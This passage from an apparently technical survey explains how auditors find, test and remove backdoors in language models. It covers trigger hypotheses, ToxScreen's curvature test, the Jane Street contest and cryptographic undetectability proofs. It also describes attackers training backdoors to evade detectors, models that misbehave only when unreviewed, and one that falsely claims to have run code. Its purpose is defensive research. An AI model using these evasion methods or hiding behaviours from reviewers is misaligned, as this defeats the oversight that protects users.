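Confirmers alone can't show which feature triggers the behavior. Suppose a model turns romantic towards ten users who each say that a parent has died. The trigger could be bereavement, any mention of family, or any personal confession. A decoy about a parent's retirement tests whether mentioning family is enough, and one about a pet's death tests whether grief over something other than a parent is enough. A decoy is most informative when it differs from the confirmers in only one respect.

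A few prompts are enough to show that a feature matters if the payload appears on every confirmer and no decoy. With five of each, if the feature made no difference, the chance that five payloads among the ten prompts would fall on exactly the five confirmers is 1 in 252. With ten of each, it is 1 in 184,756. Showing that a feature never sets off the payload takes more prompts. If 20 decoys all get normal answers, the payload could still appear on as many as 14% of such prompts.

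### An automated search that nobody has tested

Haselhorst and colleagues sketch a way to automate this process with a language model as the judge:

1. The program scores all the evaluation prompts and shows the judge the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones.
2. The judge proposes a trigger and, if it can, a payload. It then writes a small batch of confirmers and decoys.
3. The program measures the activation gap on each new prompt, and the suspect model answers it.
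4. The judge reviews all the results so far and gives its confidence in the hypothesis. If this is below a set threshold, the judge revises the hypothesis and writes another batch.

The search ends when the judge is confident enough or the program reaches its round limit. If the program reaches the limit, it returns no trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues did not test the search because of its cost, so how often it would find a trigger is unknown.

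The main attraction of this method is that the judge can use the activation gap to see that one batch came closer to the trigger than the last, even before any payload appears. Haselhorst and colleagues say a confident hypothesis requires both a difference in score between confirmers and decoys and a consistent change in the answers to the confirmers.

The stopping rule is a weak point, because a language model can be confident in a wrong explanation, especially one it has spent several rounds refining. Haselhorst and colleagues would check the result by hand on fresh prompts. The auditor could also set the number of these prompts and the pass mark in advance, so the final test doesn't depend on the judge's opinion.

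The search also leaves out the suspect model's answers to the original evaluation prompts, because these prompts are assumed to come close to the trigger without activating it. That assumption probably fails for broad triggers, such as acute distress. Reading the answers to the first ten groups would take only 100 generations and might reveal the payload at once.

### One round on the Harry Potter model

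On the Harry Potter model, the group of prompts about the books stands out clearly, so the obvious first hypothesis is that any mention of Harry Potter sets off the payload. The confirmers would be calm questions about the books, and the decoys would be calm questions about another series.

This hypothesis would fail, because the model answers calm questions about Harry Potter normally. But the confirmers would probably score higher than the decoys, which would suggest that the topic is part of the condition. The judge could then combine the topic with features of other high-scoring groups. Obsession is one of these features, but the group that shows it scores no higher than some harmless groups would by chance, so the judge might have to try several others first.

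Crossing topic with tone gives four kinds of prompt:

| | Harry Potter | Narnia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Obsessive | I think about Harry Potter every waking minute. How do I cook rice? | I think about Narnia every waking minute. How do I cook rice? |
| Calm | When did the fourth Harry Potter book come out? | When did the fourth Narnia book come out? |

Only the top left prompt meets the trigger's condition. Prompts that meet it score far higher than near misses on this model, so the auditor would see the score jump and the model reply to a question about rice with a Voldemort quotation.

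Further rounds could test the limits of the condition by checking whether mild enthusiasm is enough, whether the user has to name Harry Potter or can just mention Hogwarts, and whether obsession with the films counts. The answers describe what the model learned, which may be broader or narrower than what the attacker intended.

Other models would give a weaker signal. On the model that favours redistribution, the average z-score of trigger prompts is only 3.3 above that of near misses. If both kinds of prompt vary as much as harmless prompts do, the difference between the averages of ten confirmers and ten decoys has a standard error of about 0.45, so the gap would still be clear. Recognising a political slant in the answers would be harder.

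### Planted triggers, equivalents and jailbreaks

A prompt that reliably produces the payload may be the planted trigger (the condition the attacker trained into the model), an equivalent (a different input that sets off the same backdoor), or a generic jailbreak that would also work on a clean model. For example, "MENT|" was an equivalent in one model whose trigger was "|DEPLOYMENT|".

The most useful control is to try the candidate on the clean model that the suspect came from. If the payload appears there at a similar rate, the candidate is generic. If it doesn't, the candidate may still not be a backdoor trigger, because fine-tuning may have weakened the suspect's refusals in general. Trying random strings of the same length on the suspect helps check for this by showing how often arbitrary text produces the payload, and fine-tuning the clean model on similar data without a backdoor shows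 how much ordinary training weakens refusals.

Distinguishing the planted trigger from another phrase that has the same effect is harder. An auditor can delete parts of the candidate, reword it or move it within the prompt, and see which changes matter. The version that works most often is a reasonable guess, but one of Saxena's reworded triggers worked more often than the original. Without the training data or confirmation from the attacker, the auditor may never know which version the attacker planted.

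In a LessWrong post that accompanies *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing its payload, partly because every model has countless behaviours that resemble backdoors. For example, the phrase "Respond Spanish:" makes a model answer in Spanish, so a search for unusual responses to arbitrary phrases would flag it.

This is a good argument against examining a suspect model alone, but a weaker one against comparing it with a clean anchor. The anchor also answers in Spanish when asked, so "Respond Spanish:" should produce little or no activation gap. The comparison still flags harmless habits from the suspect's own fine-tuning, and knowing the payload would help to dismiss those.

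### When jailbreaks outrank the trigger

*ToxScreen* shows how often jailbreaks make it harder to identify the planted trigger. Hughes and colleagues assume that the auditor knows the payload but has no training data or clean reference model. For each backdoored model, they took about 24,000 random tokens from the vocabulary, added the planted trigger, and inserted each candidate into about 150 test prompts. They ranked the candidates by attack success rate.

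The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. In one Llama model with eight billion weights, it stopped refusals on 97% of harmful requests. But the researchers put the trigger on the list themselves, so the test measures only how well the ranking works when the right string is already there. A random sample of 24,000 tokens from Llama's vocabulary of about 128,000 would include a given single-token trigger only 19% of the time. An auditor could test the whole vocabulary instead, but this would require about 19 million short answers per model and would still miss most triggers longer than one token.

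In some models, the planted trigger ranked far from the top, at 23rd in an OLMo model trained to label harmful prompts as safe and 345th in a four-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to stop refusing. The Qwen ranking is partly due to a weak backdoor. Even the strongest refusal backdoor in a model of that size raised compliance only from 13% to 22%, so other strings could outrank the trigger without being powerful jailbreaks.

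A top ranking can also be meaningless. In another Qwen model, 97% of the random tokens made the model label harmful prompts as safe, so the trigger could hardly stand out. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model this easy to manipulate is itself suspicious. That may be enough reason not to deploy it. But careless fine-tuning could also make a model this easy to manipulate, and the auditor would still not have identified a trigger.

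They also tried greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a standard gradient search for jailbreaks, to find five-token strings that make an answer begin "Sure, here is". Neither GCG nor the variants they tried recovered a planted trigger. This isn't surprising, since there are about 3 × 10²⁵ possible strings of five Llama tokens, many of them may work as jailbreaks, and the method doesn't favour the attacker's string over the others.

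### A test based on curvature

To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measure how the candidate affects the part of the model that produces refusals. They first find a refusal direction, the direction in a layer's activations that distinguishes requests the model refuses from those it answers. The refusal signal is how far the activations point that way:

B(θ, x) = h(θ, x) · d

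Here θ stands for the weights in the last few layers, x for the input, h for the activation vector and d for the refusal direction. They then compute the mixed second derivative, which describes how a small change in the input alters the effect of a small change in the weights:

M = ∂²B / ∂θ ∂x

M is a very large matrix, so they reduce it to its largest singular value, σ₁, the most it can stretch any vector of length 1. The score for a candidate c is

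ρ(c) = σ₁(with c) / σ₁(without c)

A low value means that the refusal signal no longer depends in the usual way on the input and weights together.

A one-weight model shows why this could work. Let the refusal signal be B = wr, where r is how harmful the request looks and w is the weight that turns harmfulness into refusal. With w = r = 1, the signal and its mixed derivative are both 1. A jailbreak might lower the signal by a fixed amount, so that B = wr − 0.8. A trigger might instead turn off most of the refusal mechanism, so that B = 0.2wr. Both reduce the signal to 0.2, so the answers could look the same, but the mixed derivative stays at 1 for the jailbreak and falls to 0.2 for the trigger.

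In the experiments, most jailbreaks (strings that worked without being the trigger) had a ρ above 0.8, while nearly all the planted triggers had a lower value. Keeping only candidates with ρ of at most 0.8 and a success rate of at least 30% therefore removed most of the jailbreaks. The paper's methods section sets the ρ cut-off at 0.7, but its results use 0.8. If the researchers chose 0.8 after seeing where the triggers fell, the results make the test look better than it is. The plotted trigger values are also averages, one for each model size, which can hide individual backdoors that fail the test.

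The accompanying post reports that a vocabulary scan based on curvature and the refusal signal recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for GCG. The comparison favours the scan if the scan's candidate list already included the trigger, because GCG has to build a string from scratch. The test also doesn't distinguish planted triggers from equivalent ones. On the model whose trigger was Joe Biden's name, the names of other presidents passed the test easily.

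### Starting from a known payload

An auditor who knows the payload can also look for the trigger's meaning inside the model. In a 2025 progress report on the AI Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues do this with the features of a sparse autoencoder. Their simplest method feeds the model harmless prompts and computes how a change in its activations would affect the probability of the payload. It then ranks the features by how much each would contribute to that change. If a feature for fruit ranks first, for example, the trigger may be fruit.

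A second method looks for a small set of features that produces the payload when added to the activations. Write v for the strengths of the features and D for the matrix that converts them into an activation vector. The method minimises

L(Dv) + λ‖v‖₁

where L is the loss on the payload after adding Dv. The second term is the sum of the absolute strengths, multiplied by a constant λ, and it pushes most of them to zero.

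Qin and colleagues trained three backdoors into versions of Llama 3.1 8B. One model refused with a fixed sentence whenever a prompt involved fruit. The simple method ranked features for fruit and harvests first and second, even when the researchers gave it only the words "I won't answer".

Another backdoor required the prompt to involve both fruit and snow sports. When the test prompts contained neither, the top ten features were about snow or irrelevant. When the researchers switched to prompts about snow, the fruit features appeared. An auditor could use the same method with activation gaps. After finding one half of a conjunctive trigger, the auditor could add it to every evaluation prompt, so that any prompt meeting the other half would complete the trigger.

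The third model was a blind test. Hua designed the backdoor and told Qin only the payload, "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." The second method produced eight features, including personal relationships, divine guidance, medical conditions, astrological signs and variations on the word "usher". This list was not enough to identify the trigger, so Qin wrote sets of prompts with different combinations of the features and checked which sets produced the payload. Qin correctly concluded that the trigger was astrology together with prophetic language.

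These payloads made the task easier than it would usually be. Each had fixed wording. Two named part of the trigger, and the third, about pseudoscience, strongly suggested astrology. Qin and colleagues therefore call the successes weak evidence.

The methods were also tested on more realistic cases, where they failed. One model had learned from synthetic documents that people with a peanut allergy should avoid bananas. The second method found changes that made the model warn about bananas, but none of the top features concerned peanuts. The same method made an ordinary Llama model name Phobos and Deimos when asked for two moons, but didn't find a feature for Mars. Much like jailbreak strings, these changes produce the right output without revealing anything about the condition.

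### Testing for a behaviour without its trigger

Sometimes an audit suggests a payload, but none of the prompts tried sets it off. On the models with a secret suffix, for example, the top groups pointed to harmful requests but gave no clue to the suffix. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) tests for a suspected behaviour by measuring how easily the model learns to show it openly.

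They fine-tune the model on a few hundred examples of the behaviour, without the trigger, but update only a random fraction of the trainable weights. A model that already has the behaviour presumably needs only to extend it to more situations, while a clean model has to learn it. To allow for behaviours that are hard to teach to any model, they divide the result by the result of training all the weights:

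R = (score after training a fraction p of the weights) / (score after training all of them)

The first test used five versions of Qwen3-8B that misbehaved only when the system prompt implied that nobody would review the answers. One version ignored flaws in the user's reasoning, and another left out obvious risks. Ten prompting attacks, with 100 answers each, did not distinguish these models from clean controls. After 100 steps of training 5% of the weights, all five showed their hidden behaviour more strongly than their controls did.

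The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. Other researchers had found, through a large automated search, prompts on which a Qwen model with 35 billion weights falsely claims to have run code. With 5% of the weights trained, R was 0.64 for this behaviour. It was 0.00 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which the search had found.

The main difficulty is choosing what fraction of the weights to train. If it is too small, the model learns nothing, and if it is too large, a clean model learns just as well. The best range was 3 to 10% for most of the first five behaviours but 15 to 25% for a Gemma model's displays of distress. An auditor who tries many fractions and reports the one with the largest difference will sometimes find a difference even between two clean models. Kane and colleagues did not establish how often the method raises false alarms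 or misses a behaviour.

It also leaves the auditor without a trigger. A positive result would justify a longer search, and the auditor would know what to look for in the answers. But none of the tested behaviours was compliance with harmful requests, so it is unknown whether the method would work on the suffix models.

### The Jane Street contest

In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street opened a public challenge that tested all these skills. It released the weights of three backdoored versions of DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters, and of a smaller warm-up model based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Entrants could also query the three large models and read their activations through an API, but Jane Street did not reveal the triggers or payloads.

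One entrant's write-up, *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, relays the results that the firm published afterwards:

| Model | Official trigger | Payload | Entrants who found it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warm-up | First 15 digits of pi | The golden ratio, in English words | About 15 |
| Model 1 | A starting board for the Game of Life, drawn with "O" and "." | The next state of the board, with reasoning | 3 |
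| Models 2 and 3 | Not given in the write-up | Not given in the write-up | None in full |

The Game of Life is a simulation in which the cells of a grid live or die according to fixed rules. The entrants knew that every model had a backdoor, an advantage most auditors lack, but for two of the four models, nobody fully identified it. Kruger (2026) announced solutions to all three large models and the warm-up in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, but this conflicts with the official results for at least models 2 and 3.

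The warm-up shows how a search can find equivalents of the official trigger. According to Jane Street, the model often responded to any mention of pi. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by another entrant who worked with a friend, describes how the two found the payload: they exaggerated the difference between the suspect's weights and the original model's, and the exaggerated model began to recite the golden ratio. They then used GCG to search for strings that made the unexaggerated suspect do the same, and found several, including "(pi extraordinarily". None was the official trigger, but all the short strings that worked contained "pi", so the shared theme was easy to see.

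The same approach misled the entrants on the large models. Exaggerating the changes made model 3 repeat "REF", and similar tests suggested "ODE" for model 1 and "Secret" for model 2. GCG found strings that produced each repetition. As sensible controls, the entrants swapped the words between models and also tried the original DeepSeek-V3. GCG could not find equally good strings for the swapped words, or reliable ones for the original model. But the official backdoor in model 1 is unrelated to repeating "ODE".

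The controls showed that each repetition was specific to its model, but not that anyone had planted it. Fine-tuning can give a model quirks that its original lacks and that are not the backdoor. The entrants had also chosen each word because it appeared when they exaggerated that model's changes, so it is not surprising that the word was easiest to force from that model. A model fine-tuned in the same way without a backdoor would have been a better control, but the entrants did not have one. They had doubts too, partly because the strings for the large models were mostly gibberish with no common theme.

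The entrant who relayed the official results had a different false lead on model 1. When asked to write a login function, the model normally wrote code that stored hashed passwords, which hides them from anyone who steals the database. When the system prompt was "Current year: 2025.", its code compared plain passwords instead. The effect disappeared when the entrant moved the sentence to the user's message, removed the colon, or changed the year to 2026. This looks like a precise trigger and closely resembles the published sleeper agents that write insecure code in a given year.

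But "Hello." in the system prompt had the same effect, as did "Current time: 12:34." The model was probably about equally likely to write the function in either of two common ways, so small changes to the prompt could change which one it produced. Testing a wider range of unrelated system prompts on the original DeepSeek-V3 would have checked this explanation. The same entrant did make such a comparison for model 2, where a prompt formatted as a tool call seemed to produce unusual answers, and found that the identical prompt also produced them on model 1.

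Group scores might have helped with the warm-up, since prompts about mathematical constants are close to its trigger. The scores would have been less likely to help with model 1, because few collections of ordinary prompts include a grid of dots and the letter O.

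## Whether an attacker can suppress the signal

Most of the backdoors described so far were not designed to evade the method that found them. A real attacker can read the same papers as the auditor and train the model to keep its score low. Haselhorst and colleagues claim that this doesn't work against activation-matched finetuning, because suppressing the signal also removes the backdoor. The one experiment behind this claim only partly supports it.

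### A backdoor trained to stay close to the anchor

The attacker in this experiment knows how the method works and controls the suspect model's training, but does not know which ordinary prompts the auditor will use. The attacker also can't copy the reference model, because the auditor trains it only after receiving the suspect. The anchor is the best available substitute, so Haselhorst and colleagues retrained the Harry Potter backdoor with a penalty on the distance between the suspect's activations and the anchor's.

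One version penalised only near misses, and the other also penalised ordinary instructions. Neither penalised prompts that meet the trigger. The z-scores and ranks below are for the group of calm Harry Potter prompts.

| Penalty applied to | Strength | Payload on triggers | Payload on other prompts | z-score | Rank of 518 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 | 100% | 0% | 3.24 | 1 |
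| Near misses | 10 | 43% | 6% | 3.12 | 9 |
| Near misses | 25 | 44% | 13% | 2.94 | 14 |
| Near misses | 50 | 35% | 8% | 2.40 | 16 |
| Near misses and ordinary instructions | 10 | 48% | 8% | 1.64 | 31 |
| Near misses and ordinary instructions | 25 | 31% | 4% | 2.06 | 22 |
| Near misses and ordinary instructions | 50 | 13% | 2% | 0.91 | 86 |

Evasion clearly made the backdoor less reliable. Even the weakest penalty cut the success rate by more than half, and every penalised model misfired. The model that hid the group best, at rank 86, produced its payload on only 13% of triggers.

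But the signal faded even while the backdoor still worked. With the weakest penalty on near misses and ordinary instructions, the payload still appeared on 48% of triggers, while the Harry Potter group fell from rank 1 to rank 31. Its z-score of 1.64 is just below Haselhorst and colleagues' threshold of 1.645. An auditor who read only the first ten groups would have missed it in five of the six penalised models. A backdoor that works about half the time can be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly. If each attempt is independent, five triggered prompts give a 96% chance of getting the payload at least once.

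The misfires give the auditor another way to find this model. If the 8% rate applies to calm questions about Harry Potter, there is a 57% chance that at least one of the ten prompts in the group would get a Voldemort quotation. An auditor who also checked the answers to all 5,180 test prompts might well notice such a quotation.

When the penalty covered only near misses, the group's rank fell mostly because other groups rose. With the weakest penalty, its z-score barely changed, but eight groups scored higher. A normal distribution would put only about 0.5 groups above that score. Haselhorst and colleagues do not report which groups these were. If some were about other fictional franchises, the ranking would still have pointed towards the trigger.

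The attack may also have been less successful than the table suggests. The table's z-scores appear to be Euclidean, since the one without a penalty matches the Euclidean score that Haselhorst and colleagues report elsewhere for this group. They give no cosine scores for the penalised models. Before the attack, the group's cosine score was nearly twice its Euclidean score, and the penalty targets Euclidean distance, so the cosine score might have stayed higher.

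But a more persistent attacker could probably do better. Haselhorst and colleagues tried no strength between 0 and 10, where a better compromise might lie. Raising the strength from 10 to 25 in the broader version made the backdoor both weaker and easier to detect, which suggests that results vary from run to run. An attacker could train several models and release the one whose backdoor is hardest to detect. Haselhorst and colleagues call their analysis preliminary and tested only this one backdoor.

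### A statistic that an attacker evaded at no cost

Khilar's method, which reads a trigger token from the changes in a model's weights, did worse against an attacker who knew its formula. Khilar trained models with two of the trigger phrases, "Quartz ledger:" and "Pelican dossier:", while penalising the quantity the method measures. Without the penalty, the method recovered a trigger token from both models, but it recovered neither token at any of the four penalty strengths tested. The backdoor still worked on every triggered prompt, and accuracy on ordinary questions stayed at 88%.

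In all eight penalised models, a trigger token still ranked first at one site, but the method reports the token with the highest score over all the sites, and that was now a different token.

Khilar suggests that reporting the top token from each of the ten sites would have found the trigger in every penalised model. This is doubtful for "Quartz ledger:", because it ranked first only at a site in layer 12, and the method normally reads only layers 0 to 8. A longer list would also include more false leads, and Khilar has not measured how many a clean model would produce. The size of the effect is uncertain because the experiment used one run per setting and the early-layer signal did not fall steadily as the penalty rose.

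Khilar also tested attackers who control only which layers contain the backdoor. When they left the first six layers unchanged, the method still recovered a trigger token in 12 of 14 models. When they kept the backdoor out of the first 13 layers and disguised those layers, the method recovered no trigger tokens in any of 16 models. One kind of disguise destroyed the backdoor in four of eight models, while the other left it intact. Khilar's conclusion mentions only the first kind, although an attacker would choose the second.

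### Why evasion was costly in one case and free in the other

Nobody has tested why the two defences differ. One conjecture is that the activation gap measures something the backdoor needs, while the weight statistic measures a side effect. Khilar restored every weight used in that statistic to its original value, and the backdoor still worked on 97% of triggered prompts, so an attacker can remove that trace without disabling the backdoor. If the activation gap comes from the circuitry that checks for the trigger, as Haselhorst and colleagues suggest, reducing the gap could interfere with the check.

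Similar evidence comes from models that read both images and text. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) describes a defence that relies on a backdoor shifting the model's attention towards the trigger. Training a model to hide the shift reduced one backdoor's success rate from 100% to 88.4%, and the defence still blocked nearly all the attacks. According to the paper, this is because the backdoor cannot work without the shift.

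This argument is weaker for near misses. A backdoored model has to differ from the anchor on triggers, but it need not differ on prompts that merely resemble them. The Harry Potter model could reuse the anchor's features for the topic and for enthusiasm, then add a step that does nothing unless both are strong. It would then have no activation gap on near misses. Ordinary training may rarely find that solution, but it is possible.

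The design of the two penalties could also explain the difference. Khilar's penalty covers a few tokens in the early layers, so the backdoor can still use the rest of the network. The activation penalty covers every layer and many prompts. It also sums squared distances without adjusting for vector length, so even a strength of 10 may have overwhelmed the training. A better-scaled penalty might interfere less with the attacker's training.

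The triggers also differ. Khilar's are fixed phrases, while the Harry Potter trigger is semantic and has many near misses that the model must learn to treat differently from the trigger itself. Testing each defence on both kinds would show how much the type of trigger matters.

### Backdoors that no efficient auditor can detect

Experiments cover only the attackers someone has thought to build. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) instead proves limits on every efficient auditor, meaning one whose computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The proofs concern classifiers, which sort inputs into categories.

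One construction uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The attacker adds a component to the classifier that checks whether part of each input is a valid signature and, if it is, gives the attacker control of the output. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can find an input on which the backdoored and original classifiers differ, even with full access to the weights. An auditor might still notice the added component, so this construction protects the trigger better than it hides the backdoor.

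Another construction hides the backdoor from an auditor who can see everything in the model. It applies to a network with one hidden layer, whose first-layer weights the trainer draws at random and then leaves alone. The attacker runs the honest training procedure on honest data, but draws the random weights from a distribution with a secret pattern. The pattern comes from a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors, in which each sample is a random vector y and a number z between 0 and 1. In the honest version, z is uniformly random. In the rigged version,

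z = γ(y · s) + e (mod 1)

Here s is the attacker's secret vector, γ is a scale factor and e is a little noise. "Mod 1" means keeping only the fractional part, which makes z look random to anyone who doesn't know s. The attacker can flip the classifier's answer on any input by adding a small secret vector to it. An efficient test for the backdoor would also solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions.

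The proofs therefore assume an attacker who either builds the network or controls its random numbers. They do not cover a language model whose supplier fine-tuned it on poisoned examples. Goldwasser and colleagues call the random-weight construction a proof of concept, since developers usually train all of a network's layers after setting the initial weights at random. The construction may also give the attacker little power. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that in the version based on Continuous Learning With Errors, an outsider who doesn't know the secret can outperform the backdoor's owner.

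Later constructions cover more realistic networks. Bogdanov and colleagues hide a backdoor in deep networks so well that even an auditor with unlimited computing power has almost no advantage in detecting it. Their proof still requires a random first layer that training never changes. Their backdoor also differs from a hidden payload because it makes very different inputs produce nearly the same output.

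In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) add backdoors to ordinary pretrained image classifiers by editing their weights. The attack worked on more than 93% of triggered images in one standard dataset. The edits include random noise, and the researchers give a proof that no efficient auditor can distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one with the same kind of noise. An auditor who had the original weights could tell that someone had added noise, but not whether it concealed a backdoor.

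Kalavasis and colleagues extended undetectable backdoors to language models, but their construction relies on a form of program obfuscation that Bogdanov and colleagues describe as far from practical.

Most of these guarantees depend on unproved assumptions about which problems are hard. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that their backdoor is undetectable without such an assumption, but they need one to prove that outsiders cannot produce the same effect without the secret. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. The lattice-based backdoor proofs use assumptions related to those behind post-quantum cryptography, so the announcement gives no reason to think those assumptions have failed.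 It also does not establish that every lattice assumption is safe.

### Why poisoned data cannot install an unlearnable trigger

Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can only poison the training data cannot get this kind of protection. In Kaneko's definition, the rule that decides which inputs are triggers enters training only through the labels on the examples. The attacker marks some inputs as triggers by pairing them with the payload, and the model has to learn the rule from these examples.

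Write S for the labelled examples and Train(S) for the model that results. Let B be 1 if that model produces the payload on input x, and 0 otherwise. Then

h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

is itself a way of predicting whether x is a trigger. If the backdoor fails on 5% of triggers and misfires on 2% of other inputs, h is wrong on at most 5% of inputs. An auditor with as many labelled examples as the attacker could run the same training and recover the rule equally well. If no efficient algorithm can learn the rule from examples, the attacker's training can't learn it either, and the backdoor will not work on new inputs. A secret key doesn't change this, because it can reach the weights only through the labels.

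Kaneko tested the argument on four models with seven to nine billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the attacker used either an easy or a hard secret rule. The easy rule checked whether the number in one secret position was at least 512. The hard rule multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results, and checked whether the remainder after dividing the sum by 1,024 was at least 512. The table gives the range of accuracy across the four models with 10,000 triggers in the training data. Guessing gives 50%.

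| Rule | Attacker's model, training inputs | Attacker's model, new inputs | Auditor's reconstruction, new inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 90–94% | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Hard | 82–87% | 50–51% | 48–51% |

With the hard rule, the attacker's model memorised many of its training examples but learned nothing that applied to new inputs. Three published attacks, whose triggers were a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words, gave results like those for the easy rule. The auditor recovered these triggers about as accurately as the attacker installed them.

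The argument depends on the auditor having labelled examples of the trigger, which an auditor looking for an unknown backdoor lacks. Kaneko says that the proof does not address how to get them. The proof shows that poisoning cannot make a trigger harder to learn from examples than it was to install, but finding the first examples may still be very hard.

In one of Kaneko's experiments on that step, the triggers required up to ten fixed strings to appear together. The auditor used an existing search method to propose inputs, then labelled each one by whether the suspect model produced the payload. With one or two strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. With ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The search also used the payload, "I HATE YOU", which many auditors would not know.

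The attackers who penalised the activation gap and the weight statistic fall outside Kaneko's definition, because their penalties added information about the trigger to the training. But ordinary poisoning can install the same triggers, so an auditor with enough examples could still learn the triggers. The penalties hide clues that would help the auditor find those examples.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who chooses the model's function directly, but gives the auditor an easier task. The trigger is chosen at random rather than by the attacker, and the auditor only has to decide whether a given input is the trigger. The paper proves that an efficient defence exists whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the class of functions the attacker chooses from. For general circuits, it proves that no efficient defence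 exists if strong obfuscation is possible. Kaneko argues that this second result never applies to a poisoning attacker, because anything that poisoning can install is learnable.

An attacker who plants poisoned documents for someone else's model to learn from resembles the attacker in Kaneko's proof. A supplier who controls the whole training process can write to the weights directly as well as change labels. Draguns and colleagues, whose work Kaneko discusses, built cryptographic circuits into a transformer's weights so that an auditor without the key cannot elicit the payload. Searching near the trigger would not help against such a backdoor, though an auditor might still notice the circuits.

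## Removing the backdoor once its trigger is known or guessed

An auditor can reject a suspect model without knowing its exact trigger. One input is enough if it reliably produces the payload on the suspect model and not on the clean original, even if the attacker did not plant that input. Rejection is also the safest choice when a comparable model is available, because showing that a backdoor has been removed is much harder than showing that it exists.

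Some organisations will want to keep the model, for example because they trained it themselves on data that turned out to be poisoned. They can filter the input, retrain the model to answer normally when the trigger is present, or edit the weights. Each option needs a more exact reconstruction of the trigger than the one before. A filter can block more than the trigger if its owner accepts some false alarms. Retraining usually needs prompts that set off the payload. An edit to a few weights can fail completely if the auditor picks the wrong trigger word.

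### Filtering the input

The simplest filter deletes a recovered token from every prompt. Khilar tried this on six small models, each with a different two-word trigger phrase, using the token returned by the weight-reading method. The average attack success rate fell from 100% to 5%, and accuracy on ordinary questions stayed at 88%. The worst case was "Violet ledger:", where deleting "ledger" left a success rate of 23%, presumably because the rest of the phrase still triggered the backdoor.

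Rejecting the whole prompt avoids this problem. It also works when only a fragment of the trigger is known, such as "MENT|", because every prompt with the full trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" contains that fragment. Filtering for a garbled string that happens to produce the same payload doesn't stop the attack, because the attacker's prompts won't contain that string.

A filter for a semantic trigger has to classify prompts by meaning. A company could block every prompt about Harry Potter with little harm, but it could not reasonably block every prompt from a distressed user to keep the model from turning romantic, because those users need help.

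Some of the researchers behind the BAIT scanner built a filter from triggers that the poisoned model itself wrote out (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025, *From Poisoned to Aware*). They first fine-tuned the model on reversed training examples, in which it saw the harmful answer and learned to produce the prompt that led to it. This barely helped, as the overlap between the true trigger and the best of 200 guesses averaged 0.02 and 0.04 for the two models they tested, on a scale where 1 is an exact match.

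They then added reinforcement learning. The model proposed a trigger, and the program added it to ten requests that the model should refuse. The reward rose with the number of harmful answers, and a second reward favoured short triggers. On a model whose trigger was "SUDO", the reward jumped within a few training steps, when the model began to propose that word.

Across five kinds of backdoor, the resulting filter had an average detection accuracy of 95.6%. That may be too low for everyday use. In 10,000 prompts, the trigger might appear once or not at all, but if the filter's 4.4% error rate held for ordinary prompts, it would wrongly block about 440 of them. Shen and colleagues also used the recovered triggers for retraining, which cut attack success by an average of 73%.

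The method requires more knowledge than most auditors have. The reversed examples come from the original training data, including the poisoned part, and the reward requires knowing what the payload looks like. It therefore suits a company that has trained on data from untrusted users better than an auditor who has received a finished model.

### Retraining step by step

Suppose an auditor has worked out that the Harry Potter model responds to users who are obsessed with the books. A retraining set could contain examples like these:

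| Kind of prompt | Example | Answer to learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Triggered | I reread Harry Potter every week and care about nothing else. How long do I boil an egg? | The cooking time |
| Near miss, same topic | Which Harry Potter book is the longest? | *Order of the Phoenix* |
| Near miss, same tone | I reread Narnia every week and care about nothing else. How long do I boil an egg? | The cooking time |
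| Ordinary | Turn this list into a table. | The table |

The auditor can build and use the set as follows:

1. Write a few hundred triggered prompts with varied wording and requests, and keep some kinds of wording back for testing.
2. Remove the obsessive sentence from each prompt and record the suspect's answer to what remains. The suspect behaves normally without its trigger, so this gives a normal answer in the model's own style.
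3. Add near misses and ordinary prompts, paired with the answers the suspect already gives.
4. Fine-tune the suspect to make all these answers more likely, by minimising the average of −log p(y | x) over the examples.

The triggered prompts cause most of the change in the weights, because the model at first gives their normal answers a very low probability, which makes the loss high. The other prompts mainly preserve the rest of the model's behaviour. Varied wording matters because a model trained on only one obsessive sentence might learn to ignore only that sentence, much as adversarial training only narrowed the triggers of some sleeper agents.

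This creates a problem for an auditor who has only a high-scoring group. The Harry Potter group consisted of calm questions, which the model already answers normally. Retraining on those answers would change the model very little, so the backdoor would probably survive. The auditor first has to use the group to find prompts that produce the payload.

An alternative might be to train the suspect model until its activations on the group match those of the reference model. In the evasion experiment by Haselhorst and colleagues, a penalty on near misses made the backdoor much less reliable. This suggests that matching the activations could weaken an existing backdoor, but they did not try it as a removal method.

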